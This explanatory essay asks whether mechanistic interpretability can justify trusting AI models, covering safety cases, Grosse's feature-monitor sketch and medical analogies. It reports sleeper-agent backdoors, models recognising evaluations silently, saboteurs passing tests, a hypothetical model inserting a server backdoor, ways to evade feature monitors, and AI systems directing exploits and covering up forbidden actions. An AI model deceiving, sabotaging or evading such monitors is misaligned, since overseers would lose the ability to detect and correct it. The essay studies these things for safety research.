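# Can Mechanistic Understanding of an AI Model Justify Trusting It?

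## What is meant by explanation, justification and trust

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that studies which internal parts of a trained neural network produce a given output, and how. The field exists because nobody writes a modern model's rules by hand. Engineers set up a large network of simple arithmetic units, feed it data, and let an automatic procedure adjust billions of numbers to improve the outputs. The resulting system works, often very well, but the engineers have no description of how it works.

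Developers still have to decide whether to release such a system, and hospitals and banks have to decide whether to use it. Their decisions affect the people whose scans or loan applications it processes. Many researchers hope that knowing the mechanism will help with these decisions. Whether this knowledge can help depends a good deal on what "explain", "justify" and "trust" mean, and writers on the subject use all three words loosely.

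### Looking inside a model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through a series of layers, and turns the result back into text. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares activations to neural activity in a brain, which also carries information that no one can read directly.

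Much of the work is the search for features, patterns of activity that go with a concept such as smallness, Texas or a bug in a piece of code. Once researchers have some features, they trace circuits, the routes by which features switch one another on and off to produce an output. They also train probes, small classifiers that use activations to predict whether some property is present, such as whether a sentence is true. The word "feature" causes some confusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use it both for the internal pattern and for the thing in the world it stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It is safer to keep the word for the pattern, because researchers still have to find out what the pattern stands for.

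A probe can find information in a model's activations that plays no part in its output, so researchers test whether a pattern has a causal role by changing it and observing the result. In one experiment from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude to pick a sport silently and then name it. Just before Claude answered "soccer", they found a pattern linked to that word. To test whether the pattern influenced the answer or merely tracked it, they replaced it with an equally strong rugby pattern and left everything else unchanged. Claude then answered "rugby", which indicates that the pattern influenced the answer.

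The same method works on intermediate steps. Claude completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin", which it could in principle do by memorising the pair. In the experiments behind Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), features for Texas became active along the way. When researchers swapped these for California features, the answer changed to Sacramento, so the model was using the intermediate step. Researchers call it ablation when they remove activity, patching when they copy it in from another run, and steering when they push it towards a concept.

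These results are impressive but partial. Anthropic acknowledged that its 2025 method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that people needed hours to understand its output for a prompt of a few dozen words. Newer tools translate activations directly into sentences, which anyone can read, but Anthropic warns that the sentences can be wrong and sometimes contain invented details. Researchers can check a tool by trying it on a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw.

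### What a causal explanation gives

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from an old idea in the philosophy of science that an explanation answers a "why" question. A mechanistic explanation does this by identifying a system's parts, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the thing being explained. Williams and colleagues note that this kind of explanation supports intervention, because someone who knows which parts are responsible for an output also has an idea of what to change. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also ask that an explanation be faithful, meaning that its steps should match the model's steps and not just lead to the same output.

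A causal explanation identifies what produced an output but leaves open whether the output was right. For example, Anthropic found that Claude declines to answer by default, and that a feature for familiar names turns this default off. When researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features while asking about Michael Batkin, whom the model did not know, it replied quite consistently that he plays chess. Sometimes a name that looks familiar turns the default off without any intervention, and the model makes something up. This is a good causal explanation, supported by an experiment, of why the model gives a false answer.

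### Three things called justification

The word "justification" covers at least three things in this debate, and evidence for one of them can be useless for another.

Epistemic justification is good reason to believe a claim, here the claim that a model will behave acceptably in use. The reason can come from outside the model or from inside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model known only by its outputs to an oracle, which people might believe because it has been right before. Interpretability researchers want reasons based on how the model reached its answer. Both kinds of reason are legitimate, but people disagree about how strongly each supports the claim. For example, a track record is weaker evidence if the model has evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises that it is being tested, whether or not its output shows this.

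Whether it is permissible to deploy the model is a moral question that excellent evidence of accuracy may not settle. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the case of a hospital model, loosely based on a real palliative care algorithm, that predicts when individual patients will die. Even if the predictions are good and someone can explain how the model makes them, the hospital still has to decide whether to give patients this information at all, given what it may do to the rest of their lives. An explanation of the network does not help much with that decision.

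Decision-makers may also owe reasons to the individual a decision affects. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that people who decide on loans or parole have duties of consideration towards those they decide about, and that using an automated system sometimes violates these duties. A lending policy might do more good than harm overall and still leave one applicant without a decent answer. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, add that people need to see the rationale for a decision to contest it, and that seeing how the system works does not by itself reveal that rationale. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, doubt that such considerations establish a right to an explanation. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to secure something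 important, such as catching an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a general right.

Showing that deploying a model is permissible and giving a person the reasons they are owed are both forms of moral justification. Both require what philosophers call normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of an act, rather than the motivating reasons that led someone to do it.

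### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by the difference between betrayal and disappointment. People who rely on an alarm clock are disappointed when it breaks, but it would be odd for them to feel betrayed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, most philosophers now treat trust as reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what it is, proposing factors such as the trusted person's goodwill, interest in keeping the relationship going, or moral integrity. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) applies another of Baier's examples to AI. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could use them as a clock. Had he slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they relied on his habits without trusting him to keep them up. *Limits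 of trust in medical AI* (2025) reports a different distinction, in which relying on someone means predicting what they will do, and trusting them means judging that they ought to do it.

On the stricter of these views, it is doubtful that anyone can trust a language model at all. Engineers usually mean something more modest by trust. Anthropic's interpretability team says it aims to understand networks "so that we can better trust the models we build", which doesn't require the models to have goodwill. A usage that fits most of the debate defines reliance as acting on the expectation that a system will perform, and trust as reliance where either that expectation is warranted or some person or institution answers for it.

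"Warranted" can also mean more than one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified when, for example, it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the trusted party is trustworthy. Trust can be one without the other. A developer might have good evidence for trusting a model that later turns out to be untrustworthy, or might trust a model that nobody checked and happen to be right.

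### The parts of a safety case

The safety case is engineers' standard way of setting out epistemic justification. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted it in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and other industries followed. AI developers have taken it up since 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) requires the case to be about outcomes, so it is not enough for a developer to show that it followed a standard or ran the best available tests.

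A safety case has claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, add defeaters, which are sources of doubt about some part of the case. They work through a hypothetical example. The claim is that it takes at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take the AI system offline. Part of the evidence is a successful test of the emergency protocol, and the argument needs the assumption that the test resembled real conditions. Now suppose someone finds evidence that staff will not follow the protocol under pressure. That is a defeater. Philosophers distinguish three types:

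- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim itself is false.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the quality of the evidence.
- An undercutting defeater breaks the link between them, so that the evidence may be sound and still fail to support the claim.

Small doubts about the parts of a safety case add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues considered a fragment with seven independent components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% sure of the whole fragment, one must be about 99.3% sure of each component, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. A full safety case has far more components, although several independent lines of evidence for one claim could ease the problem.

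Knowledge of a model's internals can serve as evidence in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists seven families of evidence, including mechanistic evidence, test results, expert judgement, formal methods and field data. It also distinguishes normative arguments from causal ones. A safety case may contain both, but a developer who wants a normative argument has to make it separately.

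### A loan model with nothing hidden

An invented case shows how these distinctions work together. A lender scores applicants with a small neural network. Analysts have traced every internal step, and for every possible applicant the steps amount to the same sum:

score = 50 + income − debt − 10 × missed payments − 15 if the postcode is on a certain list

Income and debt are in thousands of pounds, and missed payments cover the past two years. The list of postcodes emerged in training. The lender grants a loan at 60 points or more.

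Ruth earns £32,000 a year, owes £6,000 and has missed one payment. Her score would be 50 + 32 − 6 − 10 = 66, enough for a loan, but her postcode is on the list, so the score falls to 51 and the lender refuses. When the analysts switch off the part of the network that responds to postcodes, the score goes back to 66, so they have a complete causal explanation of the refusal.

The explanation gives the lender a good deal of epistemic justification. The lender can work out any applicant's score, even for kinds of applicant nobody has tested, and knows that no hidden rule will take effect next year. No amount of testing could provide better grounds for predicting the model's behaviour. But the explanation does not show whether people with 60 points repay their loans, so the lender needs repayment records to find that out.

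It undermines the justification owed to Ruth. Her income, debts and payment history were good enough, and she was refused because of her address. Before the analysis, the lender might have told her in good faith that her own record made her a poor risk, but it can no longer do so. There may be a better reason for the postcode rule, but it is not in the network. Babic and colleagues describe a similar case, a transparent and otherwise fair method for allocating organs that marks patients down if they drive a red sports car. Anyone who learned how that method worked would trust it less.

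Whether the lender may use the model at all remains open. The answer depends on why borrowers in those postcodes default more often, if they do, and on whether the list stands in for ethnicity. It also depends on the alternative, since human loan officers might treat Ruth worse, and on what the lender would lose by dropping the 15 points. None of these facts is inside the network, so further tracing will not find them.

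In a safety case, the postcode finding would be evidence for the claim that the lender can predict the model's decisions. It would also be a rebutting defeater for the claim that the model scores applicants only on their own finances. Nobody has an explanation this complete for a large language model, so the loan model is an unusually favourable case for mechanistic understanding. Where the explanation of the loan model falls short, more detail about the mechanism would not help.

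### Four answers

People who have thought about whether mechanistic understanding can justify trust give four main answers:

- Outward behaviour can mislead, so warranted trust in a powerful model requires a look at its mechanism, which is the hope behind much of Anthropic's interpretability work.
- Thorough testing and sound institutions are enough, as they are for prescription drugs that patients take without knowing how they work, a comparison that Boris Babic drew at the panel described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*.
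- Mechanistic evidence is one part of a wider safety case and should earn its place by helping with concrete safety problems, in the spirit of Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.
- Causes are not reasons, so what a decision needs is an account of why it is correct or acceptable, as Babic and colleagues argue and as Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) do in *All you need is…. justification*.

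## The case that trust requires seeing inside the model

A model that behaves well only in the situations its testers set up can have the same good test record as one that behaves well in general. People who argue for looking inside models therefore doubt that tests alone can show which kind a developer has. The difference hardly matters for a spam filter, but it could matter enormously for a model that writes software, has access to a company's servers and helps to train its successor. They still want tests, and Anthropic, where many of them work, runs a great many.

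### What tests can miss

One problem with relying on tests is that they can miss rare failures. If a model does something disastrous in one conversation in a million, a developer who tests it on 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. Over 100 million conversations with the public, the failure would happen about 100 times. More tests would help, but only if they resemble real use, and nobody can list in advance everything that people will type into a chatbot.

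The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, make the same point about AI systems generally, and illustrate it with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers found that they could fool CLIP by sticking a written label on an object. For example, it classified an apple labeled "phone" as a phone. According to Kästner and Crook, ordinary reliability testing gave no warning of this. Many standard explanation tools highlight the part of an image that mattered most. Here they would have highlighted the label without explaining why CLIP relied on it and ignored the apple. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to text about it. Anyone who knows about those neurons can explain the mistake and predict others like it. Kästner and Crook ask what would happen if an airport's weapon-detection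 system had a similar weakness.

This is a good example, but it doesn't quite show that tests cannot find the problem. Anyone with a pen and an apple could have run the test once they had thought of it. The neurons gave researchers a reason to think of it, which is very useful when there are too many possible tests to run.

The problem gets worse if the model can recognise a test. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025) compares testing for deceit to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. You might learn something from how they answer, but you would be unwise to rely on it, because deceit is what you are looking for.

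How much a developer can learn from clean test results depends on how cautious a saboteur would be. If a saboteur gives itself away on 1% of tests, it will pass 100 tests with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, but 1,000 tests with a probability of only about 0.00004, so a thousand clean results would be excellent evidence against sabotage. However, a careful saboteur can pass every test, just as an honest model does, by misbehaving only when it is sure that the situation is real. It does not have to recognise every test to do this. A developer who began by thinking the model equally likely to be honest or a saboteur should still think so however many tests it passes.

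Anthropic has deliberately built models that work somewhat like this. In January 2024, researchers reported on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* that they had trained "sleeper agents", models that secretly act maliciously, and that the deception survived their best efforts at alignment training. In April 2024, they reported that simple probes could detect when such a model was about to behave dangerously, after it had pretended to be safe in training. The probes used the model's activations to detect a danger that its earlier outputs had hidden. But the researchers had put the flaw there themselves, so they knew there was something to find.

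Evidence also comes from a model that nobody had sabotaged. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns a model's activations into sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt version is close to the original. When Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the company found cases in which Claude recognised an evaluation and did not mention it. Nothing in the tool's training directly rewards true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with independent methods. Because a model can recognise a test without saying so, a developer who discards the tests in which it voices suspicion can't assume that the rest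 are reliable.

The argument from evaluation awareness is strongest for a model that is able to hide a bad tendency and that may or may not have one. Developers of the most capable models think their models fit this description. The argument does not apply to a model with no tendency to misbehave, or to one too weak to recognise a test, which therefore cannot withhold bad behaviour until after testing. For the weak model, the developer's main worry is whether the tests cover enough situations.

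### Amodei's brain scan

The essay by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known argument for seeing inside a model. It starts from the fact that engineers grow these systems more than they build them, so nobody can say precisely why a language model produced one word rather than another. Amodei infers that developers cannot meaningfully predict unintended harmful behaviour, and so struggle to rule it out. Jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to do what its developer forbids, are also hard to predict and rule out, because people can currently discover one only by trying it. With a clear enough view inside, a developer might be able to block all of them systematically.

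The essay also makes an argument that could appeal to sceptics. If no one can look inside a model, no one can catch it "red-handed" in a deceitful thought, so it is hard to show that the danger is real. Amodei says this leaves theoretical arguments that some people find thoroughly convincing and others find laughable. Better tools for seeing inside models could settle some of that dispute, possibly in favour of those who are not worried.

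Amodei hopes eventually to have a "brain scan" for models that would be highly likely to identify a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks, as well as a model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Developers would scan a model, train it further to treat the problems they found, and scan it again, much as doctors use MRIs before and after treatment. Amodei expected such tests to become a key part of how companies release their most capable models.

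Anthropic's stated goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei was more cautious, betting that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. The essay therefore describes a race between interpretability and AI capabilities, and much of it discusses how to win through more researchers, laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips to China, which might add a year or two. Amodei did not want governments to require the scans yet, because nobody could say what such a law should require.

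Most of this case concerns what evidence would justify trusting a model. But Amodei also calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such autonomous systems work, and writes that people "deserve" to understand their creations. These are moral claims that could be true even if tests were perfectly reliable, and the argument about deceit does not establish them.

### How much is enough?

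This argument leaves open how much of the model one must understand. Kästner and Crook think one must understand a lot. They criticise what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop a different explanation tool for each narrow purpose. One popular tool, LIME, estimates which features of an input mattered for a particular classification. Other methods show people what they would have had to change to get a different decision. These explanations can be just what a user needs, but Kästner and Crook argue that no number of them can explain how the system will behave in a new situation. They think that requires understanding its functional organisation, meaning what the relevant parts do and how they work together.

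Kästner and Crook suggest studying a trained network as biologists study an organism. Researchers would look for patterns, divide the system into functions, locate the parts that perform them, and interfere with those parts to see what changes. Kästner and Crook admit that this takes far more time and labour than running a ready-made tool. They also call it a necessary complement to testing, so in their view a developer of a high-stakes system needs both.

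Understanding a large language model as a whole is very hard. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. What the methods missed also seemed to matter. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replaced a model's activations at one layer with their feature-finding tool's reconstruction, the model usually predicted text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

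Leo Gao, who has since defended the ambitious aim of understanding networks fully, basically agreed with this assessment. In a reply to Bushnaq, he proposed also judging features by whether researchers can give necessary and sufficient explanations of when each one activates. An explanation of a "Texas" feature would then have to cover every case in which the feature is active and no others, which is much stricter than finding a dozen examples that all seem to be about Texas. This strictness matters for ruling something out. A feature that accompanies most deception is useful for catching it, but a developer who wants to conclude that the model is honest because the feature is inactive needs to know that no deception occurs without it.

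Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, however, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that networks are far more legible than the field had come to believe. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of these sides have one main job and only 2–4% remain unexplained. An earlier project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

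If this holds up, it is very good news for people who share Gao's aim, though Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes Goodfire's results but notes that outsiders cannot tell whether the techniques apply to the leading companies' models, whose designs are not public. And knowing what every neuron does would still not explain how they all work together, which is the question that interests Kästner and Crook.

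### Where the programme stands

On 3 December 2026, four weeks before the start of Amodei's target year, Anthropic's interpretability team described a change of direction in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main focus had been a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it had turned to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues some basic science on how models think and how the effects of training carry over to new situations.

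The team at the centre of the programme has put less weight on full understanding, but its reasons make looking inside the model seem more urgent. Developers have relied heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, people who read only the outputs will see less and less of how the model produces them.

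The other development was that AI systems, including Claude, had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators then wanted to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which details of the situation drove its decision. These are reasonable questions for an interpretability team, but they come up after something has gone wrong. A team can be very good at explaining an incident and still be unable to certify, before release, that there will be no more of them, which is the task Amodei's scan was supposed to help with.

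### Grosse's safety case

Roger Grosse's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) contains the most explicit attempt to write such a certificate. ASL-4 is a level for very dangerous models in Anthropic's safety policy. According to *Safety cases*, a summary of the sketches, signs of such a model include catastrophic potential for misuse and the ability to autonomously replicate in the real world and do AI research. A model like this might deliberately undermine the tests and monitoring meant to keep it in check. Grosse's interpretability sketch is a hypothetical argument for ruling that out.

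The central claim is that the model cannot sabotage the organisation or undermine its oversight without setting off a monitor on its features, which triggers a detailed analysis of the session. The claim allows for a model with very bad intentions, because the developer relies on noticing them.

Suppose a company's model is working on the code for the server that runs it, and it deliberately inserts a backdoor, a hidden way in. The code looks ordinary, and the model's written reasoning does not mention the backdoor. Under the sketch, the developer would have prepared for this by training a sparse autoencoder to produce a list of features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as combinations of a few entries from a very long dictionary. Researchers would then have worked out what the entries stand for. They could have an AI system examine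 the texts on which an entry activates, or they could instruct the model to misbehave, or perturb it until it does, and see which entries activate.

The most important entries are the features of high concern, such as "intent to carry out a harmful plan". Features of medium concern, such as deception, are a problem only in some contexts. For example, it is fine for a model to lie while playing a dishonest car salesman.

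Researchers next have to show that the features are involved in sabotage. They switch the features off in model organisms that commit sabotage. If the sabotage stops, the features were part of the cause.

Once the model is in use, inside the company or outside it, the developer monitors these features. In the server example, code reviewers might all miss the backdoor, but the harmful-plan feature would activate while the model was writing it, and analysts would review the session. The sketch is also clearer than most arguments about AI safety about what would count against it. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* quotes its rule for withdrawing the model. The developer can tolerate a few activations of the high-concern features, but after "more than a handful" it has to retire the model and return to a weaker one.

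Such a monitor would be useless if the model could learn to keep the monitored features from activating. Grosse thought that a model with no feedback from the monitor would need implausible abilities to work out how to do this, but acknowledged that a real safety case would have to justify the assumption.

Much of the developer's other evidence would still come from tests, so the sketch includes a check for evaluation awareness. Researchers find features associated with recognising a test and use steering to turn them down while a test is running. If the model behaves as well as before, its good behaviour probably did not depend on recognising the test. If it starts to misbehave, its earlier good results are very weak evidence. This check is hard to do from outside, because a tester who makes a scenario more realistic cannot be sure that the model believed it was real. But a model might represent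 "this is a test" in several ways, and turning down one of them could leave the others active. Anthropic later worked on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* lists that work among the case studies that influenced DeepMind's change of course.

Finally, the developer tests the whole method. A red team tries to produce a misaligned model organism, such as a sleeper agent, that can misbehave in some specific context without any of these checks catching it. If the red team keeps failing, the developer has some reason to expect that the checks would also catch a naturally misaligned model.

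### Finding a feature that is almost never active

Goldowsky-Dill noticed a difficulty at the start of this process. A feature of high concern must almost never activate when the model is behaving well, or the rule would force the developer to withdraw a harmless model. Even one false alarm per ten million conversations would add up to about ten in 100 million, which is more than a handful. But a sparse autoencoder generally learns only features that occur in the data researchers give it. If the model behaves well, the feature developers most want to find will hardly ever occur in that data.

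The developer therefore has to look beyond normal use, and Goldowsky-Dill goes through several ways of doing so:

- Researchers could learn the features on the base model, before safety training, and hope that they still work afterwards.
- They could record the model's activations while it processes transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not produce.
- They could ask the model to behave badly, but a developer does not want a model that will take catastrophic actions on request, so this probably isn't enough for features of high concern.
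- They could interfere with the model's activations until it misbehaves, and then hope that what they learn applies to the model in its normal state.

All of these require a feature learned in one setting to activate in another, where the model is sabotaging something of its own accord. Goldowsky-Dill thinks researchers could get enough evidence to consider such transfer likely, but would struggle to be highly confident. Features of medium concern are easier, because a model can display them harmlessly. For example, researchers may be able to learn a deception feature from a model's lies in a game of Mafia, then check whether it activates when the model assures a programmer that compromised code is safe.

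Realistic model organisms would help check the transfer, but they are also hard to obtain. Researchers know how to make sleeper agents by poisoning the training data, but making a realistic model that schemes for reasons of its own is much harder. A developer could wait for the first model that really schemes against it and study that one, which Goldowsky-Dill calls "a risky game to be playing".

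The sketch had already listed finding such features as an open problem, and Grosse conceded in his reply to Goldowsky-Dill that it was not obvious anyone would solve it. If no single feature is a good enough sign of bad intent, the monitor might use circuits or a rule that combines features. For example, it could raise the alarm when the harmful-plan feature is active and the features for attributing thoughts to a fictional character are not. This would keep a model from setting off the alarm whenever someone asked it to write a thriller. It would help much less with the shortage of examples, since researchers would still need cases of real sabotage to find out whether the combination appears in them.

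### Could sabotage bypass the feature?

Suppose researchers find the harmful-plan feature, and switching it off stops the sabotage in every model organism they try. This shows that these organisms could not commit sabotage without the feature. The central claim still does not follow, because the safety case requires that the released model be unable to commit sabotage without activating some feature on the list. Even if the experiments are flawless, another combination of features might play the same role, the researchers might have missed a feature, or part of the mechanism might not consist of features at all. In safety-case terminology, this gap is an undercutting defeater.

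Gao's standard would close this same gap. Switching a feature off in a few model organisms shows that sabotage requires it in those models. To know that sabotage always requires it, researchers would need something close to a complete account of how the model could commit sabotage, but Grosse's sketch was meant to work without one.

One participant in the discussion of the sketch offered a more modest defence. Suppose researchers found a feature that was necessary for sabotage in a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and found it without much searching through the sabotage cases, so that they were not just fitting a pattern to their examples. The participant would then be more than 80% confident that the feature would catch any particular sabotage attempt by a released ASL-4 model. If the developer could also use a detection to produce convincing evidence and shut the model down,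 the risk would fall by a factor of more than five. But the participant thought researchers were unlikely to find such a feature, and worried that it might produce too many false alarms.

A fivefold reduction in risk would be valuable, but it falls well short of the claim that the model will be "unable" to sabotage the organisation undetected. Repeated sabotage attempts would not necessarily make detection more likely, since a model whose sabotage bypasses the feature once may well bypass it every time. Grosse acknowledged that none of the sketches fully succeeded in addressing the risk. More capable models will probably make the problem harder, because they will have more ways to commit sabotage, including ways that no one has built into a model organism.

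## The case that tested performance is enough

Grosse's safety case may need a nearly complete account of the model, which nobody yet has. Some philosophers of science and medicine think developers don't need one. Patients are usually right to take drugs that nobody can fully explain, because researchers have tested the drugs on many people and measured the outcomes. On this view, a developer should test a model thoroughly on the task it will do, compare it with the alternatives, and keep checking it once it is in use.

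### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made this argument in reply to critics who think doctors should not rely on AI systems that cannot explain their recommendations. These critics want medical AI to meet the standard of a structural engineer, who can say why a bridge will stand. London thinks this standard is reasonable for bridges, because engineers know nearly all the causes that matter, but doctors often lack that knowledge. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works.

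Medical theories also have a poor record as predictors. Drug developers choose candidates partly based on theories about the disease, yet about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. Half of those that reach the large final trials fail there. Some theories led to serious harm before anyone tested them properly. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, and clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong.

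London also thinks that the critics compare AI with an idealised doctor. A clinician who judges that a drug will suit a particular elderly patient relies on associations in the clinician's own brain, which nobody can inspect. Researchers can at least run a computer model on thousands of past cases and count its mistakes. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because choosing a simpler model that is less accurate means missed diagnoses and needless tests.

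A well-known pneumonia model is a hard case for this view. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated people with asthma as being at lower risk than average. Hospitals typically send these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care is why fewer of them die. A hospital that used the scores to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma. The researchers preferred a less accurate but more transparent model, in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under standard care, which was all its data could support. The mistake would be to use it to decide how much care a patient needs without validating it for that purpose.

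London is probably right about where the mistake lies, but an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal it, because the patients in the test data had also received intensive care. Someone has to notice that the model treats asthma as a sign of lower risk, which is much easier if they can see how the model uses asthma. Otherwise, the hospital has to try the new policy and see which patients get worse.

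### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These people are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. Doctors prescribed such drugs widely because it seemed that suppressing the beats would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to find out whether they did. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators recruited 2,309 heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. They first tried the patients on encainide, flecainide or moricizine and used heart recordings to check whether the extra beats subsided. Only the 1,727 patients whose extra beats subsided went on to the main part of the trial, where the investigators randomly assigned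 them to a drug or a placebo.

So the first half of the mechanism had already worked in every patient in the main comparison. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 taking the matching placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The investigators still did not know how the drugs had caused the extra deaths, but they did not need to know this to advise doctors to stop giving the drugs to such patients.

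### When a mechanism is good evidence

Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, uses cases like this to explain how mechanistic reasoning goes wrong. Howick defines it as a chain of inferences from a treatment, through the relevant mechanisms, to an outcome that patients care about. The chain has to include every mechanism that matters, so a true description of one mechanism is not by itself evidence that the treatment helps. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) say in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* that the drugs in CAST activated another mechanism that nobody had suspected. Even familiar mechanisms can respond unpredictably when doctors intervene on them. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat.

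Howick still thinks mechanistic reasoning can be strong evidence under two conditions. Researchers must have established which mechanisms link the treatment to the outcome and how those mechanisms behave under treatment. They must also take into account that these mechanisms are complex and produce their effects only with some probability.

Large goitres, for example, can obstruct the airway. Clinical studies have found radiotherapy generally safe. It shrinks the goitres, and a smaller obstruction makes it easier to breathe. This chain of reasoning has no obvious gaps, but researchers still ran a trial and found that radiotherapy did help patients breathe. Howick wonders whether the trial was even ethical.

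The invented loan model would meet Howick's conditions for predicting which applicants the lender refuses, but no large language model meets them yet. A developer who concludes that a model is safe because a harmful-plan feature is inactive is in much the same position as a cardiologist who saw the extra beats stop.

However, medicine's bad experiences with mechanistic reasoning may not carry over to neural networks. Researchers can read every number in a network, change one of them, and run the same input again as often as they like, which no cardiologist can do with a patient. Mechanistic reasoning could therefore become reliable for networks long before it becomes reliable for the heart.

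CAST is also a less clear-cut example than it first appears. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, sets out the philosopher Bennett Holman's objection that cardiologists had disagreed about the drugs all along. Bernard Lown, who promoted the idea that extra beats can lead to sudden death, thought only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. But drug companies backed the cardiologist who ran a conference on what evidence regulators should require. The conference favoured approving drugs that were shown to suppress extra beats, without requiring evidence that they prevented deaths. On Holman's account, the disaster is evidence about commercial influence at least as much as about mechanisms.

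This is also a problem for people who rely on tests, because the drugs had passed tests that measured the wrong thing. A score on an AI benchmark can be just as poor a substitute for the outcome people care about. This doesn't undermine London's position, since London wants trials to measure outcomes that matter to patients. But a developer who says a model did well in tests should also have to say what the tests measured.

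### Reliability without inspection

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) address why a good record should justify believing a computer simulation's results when nobody can follow how they come about. Simulations usually have far too many steps for anyone to check. Durán and Formanek call a process epistemically opaque to a person who cannot access and survey all the steps of its justification. If scientists had to check every step before believing a result, they could not believe most of their simulations.

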